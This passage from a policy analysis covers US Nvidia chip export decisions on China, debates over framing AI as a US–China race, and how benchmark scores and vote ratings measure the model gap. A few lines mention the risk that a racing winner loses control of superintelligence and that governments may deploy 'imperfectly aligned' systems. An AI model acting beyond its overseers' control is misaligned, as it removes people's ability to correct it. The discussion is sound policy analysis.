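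Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler worked with Nvidia on the terms for its sales. Rhodium Group also cites reports that the department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department's export-control bureau, and that it delayed for months putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. Although officials don't profit from chip sales as Nvidia does, licensed sales can bring the government revenue, and they give the president something to offer Beijing in trade talks.

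### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20, a cut-down version of its H200 chip, to comply with earlier export limits. The Biden administration allowed its sale, but the Trump administration restricted it in April 2025. Nvidia said the restriction would cost it $5.5 billion, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*. That spring, Huang told reporters in Washington that China was "right behind us" and praised Huawei's progress in computing and networks.

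That June, the Commerce Department said China would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. This favoured keeping the ban, since China would have had few chips of its own to replace the H20. TechSpot's *US tech czar warns China is only two years behind* reported Sacks's warning that China was about two years behind in chip design. That estimate favoured selling before Huawei could expand. Both assessments could be true, because a company may design a good chip and be unable to make many.

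In July the administration reversed the ban. Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip", meaning an outdated one, and said the sales would take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). There was little public evidence to support the change. Huang had campaigned for it for weeks, and Sacks defended it in interviews with an argument about Huawei's future. Neither man explained how much business Huawei could lose when, by Commerce's figure, it had so few chips.

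Critics disputed both the description of the H20 and the fear of Huawei. Wccftech reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called the H20 a powerful chip that had played a significant role in the rise of companies such as DeepSeek. Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025), in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*, discussed whether high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools might matter even more than the H20. If so, Washington could limit Huawei's growth by withholding them, whatever it decides about finished chips.

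In August the White House announced that the government would take 15 per cent of revenue from the sales, but it never received the money. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress in December 2026 that the company had declined to pay without a legal requirement and had shipped few H20s anyway. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) gives page references to the testimony.

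Nvidia shipped so few chips partly because Beijing didn't want them. In September 2025, Beijing ordered Chinese companies to stop buying from Nvidia, the same week that Huawei announced a new AI chip. Sacks cited both events as evidence that Washington should loosen its controls, according to Benzinga's *White House AI Czar David Sacks Warns Washington Must Let US Chipmakers* (2025). But the order could equally be evidence that loosening controls doesn't create dependence if Beijing blocks the purchases.

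### The H200 decision

Three months later the administration offered China a much better chip, the H200, which by the Council on Foreign Relations' figures has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Teter testified that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licences for the H200 because he thought that older chip could help Nvidia compete with Huawei. Huang met Trump on December 3, and on December 8 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. According to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, some officials saw this chip as a compromise, since Nvidia had earlier pushed to sell a version of its newer Blackwell chip.

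Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China relied on a high estimate of Huawei's capabilities. In Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), a person familiar with the deliberations said Trump saw less security risk in the sale because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market with them. They focused on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, and found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. They also expected that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. In Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*, aides said the policy would preserve a lead of about 18 months for American buyers.

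Moolenaar challenged the estimate within days in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He pointed out that the CloudMatrix beats Nvidia's system only by using more than five times as many chips. Comparing single systems shows what one well-supplied Chinese customer could do, but China's total compute depends on how many such systems Huawei can build, and Moolenaar put China far behind on that measure.

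Moolenaar also questioned where the 910C came from. The research firm TechInsights had found that companies in Taiwan and South Korea made its critical components, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had produced nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. The number of 910Cs in use could therefore reflect a stock of foreign parts rather than an ability to make more. Moolenaar argued that after Washington acted against TSMC, Huawei would have to make the chip in China and might not be able to do so at scale.

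The forecast of a few million chips was also at least ten times Commerce's figure for 2025 output. The Council on Foreign Relations considered two million Huawei AI chips in 2026 a very aggressive assumption, and noted that Huawei's published plans included no chip more powerful than the H200 until late 2027. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that China's inability to make advanced chips at scale was the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. Pottinger (2026) names Huang among the influential people who say China is catching up.

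The officials' comparison does support the narrower claim that withholding the H200 might not keep a particular capability from China's armed forces, because a few Huawei systems could be enough to provide it. The comparison is of little use for judging whether withholding the chip would limit how much AI China as a whole can develop and run. The administration may also have had reasons unrelated to Huawei. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) described the decision as an effort to steady relations with Xi, and Teter said the administration wanted more money for the Treasury. Moolenaar requested the evidence and analysis behind the decision, with a deadline of January 15, 2026.

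According to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), Trump considered shares of 5, 10, 15 and 25 per cent and chose 25 even though Huang told him it would make sales unviable. American law bars export taxes, so officials planned to route the chips from Taiwan through the United States and collect the money as an import tariff, as Stocktwits' *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* (2025) reports. The tariff took effect in January. It works against the policy's stated aim, because Nvidia must either charge Chinese customers more or accept less profit on chips that are supposed to win business from Huawei.

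At Kessler's request, Teter sent drafts of the licence terms to future customers ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and passed their edits to the government. This was a practical way to find terms that buyers would accept, but it gave those companies a say in how closely they would be checked. Teter said that detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. He knew of no Nvidia inspections inside China to confirm who was using the H200s. He also said he had seen little evidence that China's armed forces used Nvidia chips at scale, but this is weak reassurance because Nvidia has limited knowledge of how its Chinese customers use its chips.

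### Beijing's response

Trump said Xi had responded positively to the offer. But four days after the announcement, Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He soon told Hewitt that Beijing had understood the American plan and was keeping Nvidia out to give Huawei the market, in effect a huge subsidy. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that in January a vice-president of China's semiconductor industry association advised companies to be cautious about ordering H200s.

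By May 2026 Washington had approved licences for selected Chinese customers, and Nvidia shipped H200s to China in the quarter that ended on July 26. These sales brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia said Chinese restrictions had stopped it from selling the full number of chips its licences covered. Teter later testified that the shipments had ended after a relatively small number.

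This is a serious problem for the dependence argument, whose proponents tend to treat China as a single buyer. Large Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips enough to negotiate over licence terms, and others rent them abroad. Beijing is willing to leave those companies short of chips for the sake of its own chip industry. Washington can't make China dependent by permitting sales if Beijing limits purchases.

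In December 2025, however, the Council on Foreign Relations called Beijing's rejection of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, because China was too short of compute to turn any away. The offer of the H200 was consistent with that view, but Beijing then restricted the H200 too. It could still be holding out for Blackwell. In Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*, Huang said that China won't accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer "the most competitive chips we can". If he is right, Washington could keep China dependent only by selling it chips close to the best, which Sacks opposes.

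### How good Chinese chips have to be

The argument holds only if Chinese chips are good enough that denying China American ones is futile, yet poor enough that Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's. Huang has stressed both conditions. In December 2025 he said American chips were generations ahead. In May 2026 he said China had all the chips it needed, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

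In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Huang on why China buys from Nvidia at all if it can manage without. "Because our chips are better," Huang replied, before pointing out that Huawei had just had a record year (transcript from Ray Data Co, 2026). Both claims can be true if Chinese chips are good enough to use but worse than Nvidia's. A company without Nvidia's chips could then carry on with Huawei's at higher cost, but would choose Nvidia's if it were free to.

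Huang's other reply is that a lost computing market is hard to win back. In an exchange summarised in Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), Patel objected that Tesla's cars and Apple's iPhones had sold well in China without locking customers in. Huang answered that computing is different and cited x86 and ARM, two chip designs that have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them. The examples are good evidence that developers stay with a platform when they can, but weaker evidence about China, where the government is prepared to make them move. The same reliance on existing software would then help Huawei keep them.

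The argument that Nvidia's sales would deprive Huawei of revenue holds only if customers who buy H200s would otherwise have bought Huawei chips. Moolenaar's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that China was so short of advanced chips that the government was rationing its main chipmaker's capacity in Huawei's favour. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, H200 sales add to China's compute without reducing Huawei's revenue. They would start to hurt Huawei once it had chips to spare, but by then Chinese buyers would need Nvidia less.

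The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. The sales would increase China's total compute unless they reduced its own chip production by an equal amount in later years.

In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, if Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the United States has five times as much compute as Chinese firms if China's chip production grows slowly, and three times as much if it grows quickly. If Washington strictly enforces its controls and withdraws the H200 licences, the United States has 17 times as much with slow growth and five times as much with fast growth. Even if strict controls led to a Chinese chip boom, the American advantage in compute would be about the same as under the looser policy with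 no boom.

Huang and Sacks can answer that compute inside China is the wrong measure, because they mainly fear that Huawei will supply the rest of the world. Huawei can do that only if it has chips to export. As long as Chinese customers buy everything it can make, that danger is some years away, and Washington has time to see whether Huawei's production grows before deciding how many chips American companies may sell to China.

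## Two arguments against treating AI as a race with China

Both sides of the chip dispute want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. So does the Trump administration, which called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Critics of this aim make two distinct arguments. The diffusion argument is that a few months' lead in models matters little, because countries gain power by spreading a technology through their economies. The security-dilemma argument is that believing in a race creates the danger, because each country's efforts to stay ahead give the other a reason to speed up.

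A reader can accept one argument and reject the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose a race partly because they think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could give its owner a decisive advantage. Someone who holds the diffusion view would doubt that it could, but might still want the United States to compete hard with China over adoption.

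### How diffusion makes countries powerful

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding sets out the theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Most accounts of how technology shifts the balance of power focus on leading sectors. In these accounts, a country that invents and dominates a new industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, grows faster than its rivals and overtakes them. Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry but need years of further invention and reorganisation in each.

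The gains from such technologies therefore come late. American cities had electric power stations in the 1880s, but factories got most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after they had replaced the shafts and belts of a central steam engine with separate motors and rearranged the work around them. A head start of a few months is very small compared with a delay of decades. In Ding's theory, the advantage goes to the country that can train large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply the technology.

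Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had scientists as good as Britain's, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and maintain iron machinery in many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its manufacturing. In the third, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding credits the wider spread of computers in the United States and the many American universities that taught computer science.

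A country with weaker AI models can gain more from AI than its rival if more of its firms use them. Suppose all firms are the same size. If one country's models raise a firm's output by 10 per cent and 30 per cent of its firms use them, the country's output rises by 3 per cent. If another country's models add only 8 per cent but 60 per cent of its firms use them, its output rises by 4.8 per cent.

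The theory is based on only three cases, all about economic power over decades, so it is little help in assessing the risk of a cyberattack next year. AI might also spread faster than electricity did, since a company can start using a model without rebuilding its factory. Ding would reply that the company still has to reorganise its work to get the large gains.

### China's other races

Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, makes a similar argument about Beijing. He told the House select committee that Chinese policymakers aim to improve many industries and services with AI, not to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. He says Chinese companies are competing to make models efficient, get people to use them and put AI into physical machines.

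Chan expects China to do best with physical machines. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he explained that China has the world's largest supply chain for robot parts and the most factories that could use robots. Robots at work produce data that their makers use to train better robots, which more factories then buy. The Chinese company Unitree announced that it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. On the same podcast, David Edelman, a technology official in the Obama White House, compared the contest with 5G mobile networks, where American officials found themselves relying on foreign equipment.

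Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, also rejects the idea of a single race. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), he lists five: races to reach the frontier, to adopt AI across the economy, to supply other countries' AI systems, and to adopt AI in government and the armed forces, plus a race to the bottom that both countries should avoid. He thinks the United States has a meaningful lead at the frontier, but that China is either much closer or ahead in almost every other race.

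Leads in models may also be short because ideas spread. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to spend extra computing time reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. On this view, the leader's progress helps its pursuers by showing them which approaches work. Arbel and Tokson concede that American and allied leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. This is a good reason to expect a lead in chips to last longer than a lead in models.

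The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to seven months in models effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces also take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. They need clean data, secure systems and clear rules about who is responsible, and many AI programmes stall between prototype and routine use. The main exception is cyber operations, where Chan himself wants the United States to keep a lead.

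### Who is ahead in diffusion

Even if diffusion decides the outcome, it is unclear which country is winning. Chan and Kahl see adoption as a Chinese strength. Ding's theory supports their emphasis on diffusion, but he disagrees about China. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, which introduces an interview with him, cites his 2023 argument that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. His cautionary example is the Soviet Union, where outsiders overrated the economy because of scientific achievements that it was slow to use.

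CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that comparisons of AI adoption in the two countries contradict one another, depending on the survey and its criteria. Stanford University's AI Index, which The Cipher Brief cites, ranked the United States only 24th in the world for adoption in 2026, at 28 per cent, against 61 per cent in Singapore. That is a poor result for the country with the best models, and it supports Ding's point that invention and adoption are separate, but it doesn't show that China is ahead. Such surveys also tend to count a worker who sometimes asks a chatbot a question the same as a factory that has reorganised production around AI, and in Ding's theory only the second matters much. Faster productivity growth in the industries that have adopted AI most heavily would be better evidence.

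### Policies for faster diffusion

Chan would keep export controls on the best chips and chipmaking tools, and restrictions on Chinese organisations linked to the armed forces. But he regards these as partial solutions and wants most of the government's effort to go into American AI. His first concern is electricity. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use about 9 per cent of the country's power in 2030, so he proposes faster permits, more staff to approve grid connections, and help with transformer shortages. He would also offer American companies incentives to release open-weight models, and give university researchers access to large amounts of compute.

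Ding's theory is also a reason to train ordinary engineers and technicians, who get less attention in Washington than elite researchers. Officials who accepted it would judge success less by whether a Chinese model had matched an American one on a test, and more by whether American hospitals, manufacturers and small businesses were using AI well.

The diffusion argument gives only weak support for selling chips to China, though supporters of chip sales sometimes sound close to it because they also care about whose technology the world uses. Spreading AI takes compute too, since every factory or clinic that uses a model needs chips to run it. If China's main strength is adoption, chips for running models could matter as much to American policy as chips for training them, and selling China large numbers of either would help it where it is already strong. Chan himself argues for restraint on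 different grounds, because he expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

### The security dilemma and the spiral

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself look like preparation for attack and lead its rival to arm. The American political scientist John Herz named it in 1950, and another, Robert Jervis, explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) how it leads to a spiral.

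The spiral starts when a state that wants only to be safe buys weapons. Its rival cannot tell why, so it buys weapons too. The first state assumes its rival knows the purchase was defensive, so it concludes that the rival must be planning an attack and arms further. Both end up less safe, although neither wanted a conflict.

Jervis contrasted this spiral model with a deterrence model, in which the rival really wants to expand and sees restraint as weakness. Building up arms makes war more likely if the rival is frightened, while holding back makes it more likely if the rival is aggressive, so officials must judge the rival's intentions before they can know which policy is safer.

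In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis added that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when offensive and defensive weapons look the same. AI meets the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them, and the same chips can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Opinions differ on whether it meets the first. Edelman thinks AI could favour defenders in cybersecurity because so much software is badly protected, but some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could help find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles. AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so the two governments could reach very different estimates of who is stronger.

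### The race as a belief that makes itself true

Researchers have applied this reasoning to AI for years. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the point that talk of an AI race carries risks beyond those of an actual race. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom have a commercial interest in it. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to artificial general intelligence as real, but mostly between American companies.

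Arbel and Tokson describe how believing in an AI race with China could start one. They write that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma. American leaders say they are in a race and increase investment. Chinese leaders take the investment as a sign of hostile intent and respond in kind, and American leaders then treat that response as proof that the race was real.

The belief also affects policy at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use the idea of an arms race to oppose regulation, and that this idea reduces international agreements to statements of principle. Arbel and Tokson cite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", or AI that does not reliably do what people intend. If each government accepts imperfect alignment because it believes the other already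 has, both will use less reliable systems. Edelman worries about a crisis in which such a system shoots down an aircraft by mistake and no one can explain to the other side what happened.

The evidence that American controls have changed China's conduct is stronger than the evidence that American rhetoric has. China had been trying to build a chip industry for decades, but Chan says the effort was greatly intensified by the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and on sales of advanced chipmaking machines, and by the controls of 2022 and 2023. Edelman asks whether American restrictions and statements created "a self-fulfilling prophecy" by strengthening the economic nationalists in Beijing, and says we may never know. Arbel and Tokson say only that the race metaphor "may" have the effect they describe.

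Rendall and colleagues think the spiral is still at an early stage. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research, and Washington has allowed H200 sales to China, which they see as a sign that even the United States is not racing consistently.

### A worked example

A simple game shows how much depends on what each government believes about the other. Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to race or to hold back on the most dangerous AI development, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives each outcome an invented value for the United States, where higher is better.

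| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Only the value of racing alone is in dispute. Let p be the probability that China holds back. If the United States holds back, it gets 4 if China does too and 0 if China races, so its expected payoff is 4p.

If racing alone is worth 3 and p is the chance that the other side holds back, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is worth 4p, so it is better when p is above two thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning and races only if it fears that the other will.

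If racing alone is worth 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. That is more than the 4p from holding back, whatever the probability p that China holds back, so the United States should race even if it is certain that China will not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. Holding back can be the better choice only if racing alone is worth less than 4, the value of mutual restraint.

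American officials also have to estimate how much China would gain from racing alone. If the payoff is 5, China will race whatever the United States does, and the United States should race too, because it would get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the payoff is 3, China will hold back when it trusts the United States enough. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that China prefers mutual restraint and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance that it trusts the United States enough to hold back. Then p, the chance that China holds back, is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. That is just under two thirds, so the United States should race even though China is probably willing to stop. If reassurance raises the chance of sufficient trust to 90 per cent, p rises to 72 per cent and the United States does better by holding back.

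The same example shows how talk of a race could do harm. Suppose China has the same payoffs, values racing alone at 3 and at first puts the chance of American restraint at 75 per cent. Holding back is worth 3 to China and racing is worth 2.75, so it holds back. If American speeches about dominance lower its estimate to 60 per cent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. Its preferences haven't changed, but American officials who see it racing may conclude that it would have raced whatever they said.

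Real governments can hold back partly, watch each other and adjust, which makes cooperation easier than if each had to choose once without knowing the other's choice. This helps only if each government can see what the other is doing.

### Replies from supporters of a lead

If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a short lead could become a large advantage, as Anthropic argues. In the game, this would raise the value of racing alone from 3 towards 5. It would also weaken the diffusion argument, because the leader might use its better AI to speed up adoption as well as research.

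Arbel and Tokson answer that returns to research usually diminish, and that chips and electricity will limit growth. They say competitors will soon catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves. That last claim holds only if the leader's progress slows, because if both sides speed up equally, the follower stays as many months behind as before. They were also writing in May 2026, before the faster progress that Amodei has reported since that summer. Their argument is stronger for factories and armed forces, where the speed of change depends largely on people and equipment.

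Racing alone might also be worth much less than it seems, because the winner could lose control of what it builds. If victory is worth 5 with control and −10 without it, a 10 per cent chance of losing control lowers the average to 3.5. That is below the dividing line, so restraint can again be the better choice. But officials may not reason this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative is to fall behind a rival.

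Verification is a harder problem for the security-dilemma argument. A country that promises restraint but races in secret gets the payoff for racing alone, while its honest rival gets 0. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting chips would then stop working, and either government might refuse closer inspection.

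Some supporters of an American lead see it as a substitute for trusting China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it for safety, much as Amodei now proposes. In the game, a lead makes holding back alone less harmful. If holding back alone is worth 1 to the United States instead of 0, it needs to be only 50 per cent confident that China will hold back too, not 67. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters in May 2026 that useful talks with China on AI were possible because the United States was ahead, according to The Cipher Brief. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumed both that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. An American lead may also give China a reason to race.

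Many supporters of racing say that Beijing will compete whatever Washington does. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes this assumption as common. Edelman partly supports them. He rejects the race as a description of American policy but calls it "more baked into the dynamic in China", where it is a political and economic imperative. If Beijing's preferences are fixed, American restraint gains nothing and the spiral model does not apply.

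China would probably pursue its own chips and robots under any American policy, but officials can infer little from that about whether it would rush to build superintelligence without adequate safety work. An official could accept that industrial competition is permanent and still think that mutual restraint on the most dangerous systems is possible. Whether such restraint is possible depends on what Chinese leaders want from AI.

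### Policies for avoiding a spiral

If the spiral model is right, American policy should aim to change Beijing's estimate of American intentions and make restraint less risky for both sides. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety both on its own and with China, and they regard joint safety research as the cooperation most likely to survive if larger agreements fail. Such research would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. They are also interested in proposals to develop AI that favours defenders, which would ease the first of Jervis's two conditions.

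Arbel and Tokson would stop describing AI as a race and weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as the government does with rules for medicines or cars. They also favour common safety standards, a measured pace in developing the most advanced AI, and agreements on military AI. Chan proposes shared safety protocols and a channel for warning about suspicious use of models, partly because criminals can combine American and Chinese systems to evade each company's safeguards. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to open in September 2026 is a modest step of this kind. Safety rules at home and better defences are worthwhile whatever Beijing wants, but a slowdown that depends on Chinese restraint makes sense only if an official thinks that restraint is likely enough.

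The two arguments conflict when applied to the armed forces. If diffusion decides military power, the Pentagon should put AI into its units as fast as it can use it effectively. Chinese planners would likely see that as more threatening than a better model in a company's laboratory, and it is the kind of step that starts a spiral. An official who accepts both arguments could push hard for adoption in hospitals and factories, while giving priority in the armed forces to systems that protect networks and bases over those that help select targets.

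## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

The disputed policies all depend partly on how far Chinese models trail American ones, but estimates of the gap from 2026 use different units. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates four months, and NIST published CAISI's estimate of eight months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of up to nine months.

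The four figures differ mainly because they describe different things, so all of them could be right. Stanford's is based on people's votes on pairs of answers. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, and CAISI's figure covers a single Chinese model in April 2026. Ahmed's is an upper limit on how far Chinese models may fall behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

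### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five domains. Two of the nine are unpublished, which makes it hard for developers to train their models on the questions. CAISI built one, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside organisations may have seen.

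The table compares DeepSeek's scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (unpublished) | 78% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (unpublished set) | 79% | 46% |
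| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

Both models got nearly every mathematics question right, so those tests barely distinguished them. Most of the difference comes from the cyber challenges and the two unpublished tests.

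To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It gives equal weight to each domain and to each test within a domain. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where every additional 200 points triple the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

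GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on that scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high as DeepSeek's. In later evaluations CAISI describes the scale as multiplying the odds by ten for every 400 points, which would make them about 14 times as high. By either calculation, a task that DeepSeek solves half the time is one that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the time.

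The same 460 points matter much less on easy tasks. If DeepSeek solves a task 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 99 per cent, and few users would notice the difference. If DeepSeek solves it 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 60 per cent. A company that uses AI for routine paperwork may therefore find the two models almost equal, while a laboratory working on hard problems would find a large gap.

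CAISI converted the score into a lag in months by looking for an earlier American model of similar ability. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. But on CAISI's scale Opus 4.6 scored 999, so its odds of solving a task were about three times V4 Pro's.

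The two estimates differ by six months because they rely on different tests. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, so its estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But outsiders can't rerun the unpublished tests, and the result depends on weighting the five domains equally. For someone who needs a model only for mathematics and science, CAISI's data show almost no gap.

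Two months later the gap was smaller, at six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, had claimed that its model ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent against 61 for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker there than even Opus 4.6.

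### What a percentage gap means

Stanford's 2.7 per cent figure comes from ratings based on public votes, in which users read two models' answers to the same question and choose the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and led the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7 per cent, according to an AI-generated digest that Caixin Global attached to its article. That works out at about 39 points.

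In such a system, the chance that one model wins a vote against another depends on the difference, d, between their ratings:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 39-point difference means voters would slightly prefer the American model, choosing it about 56 per cent of the time.

The percentage has no meaning, because only differences between ratings predict votes. The organisers could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, but the 39-point gap would become 1.6 per cent. Subtracting 1,000 points would make it 8.4 per cent.

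Stanford's figures show that the leading Chinese model was closer to its American rival in early 2025 than a year later. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1, with a rating of 1,400, trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 0.4 per cent, or about 6 points, which is equivalent to the American model winning 51 per cent of votes. Caixin Global nevertheless presents the 2026 result as near-parity.

CAISI's scale and the voting scale can be compared because every 400 points multiplies the odds by about ten on both. Stanford's 39-point gap raises the odds of winning a vote by a quarter, while CAISI's 460-point gap raises the odds of completing a task at least twelvefold. Voters often ask questions that both models can answer well, and they may prefer an answer for its style. CAISI's tests include tasks that many models fail. A company choosing a chatbot for customers might reasonably care more about the votes, but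 votes are poor evidence about military or scientific uses.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then by 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent.

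Percentage differences are more meaningful for test scores than for ratings, because a test score of zero means that a model solved nothing. But they can still understate a large difference when both models are near full marks. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90 per cent. The Chinese model scored about 6 per cent lower but got two and a half times as many questions wrong.

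### From scores to months

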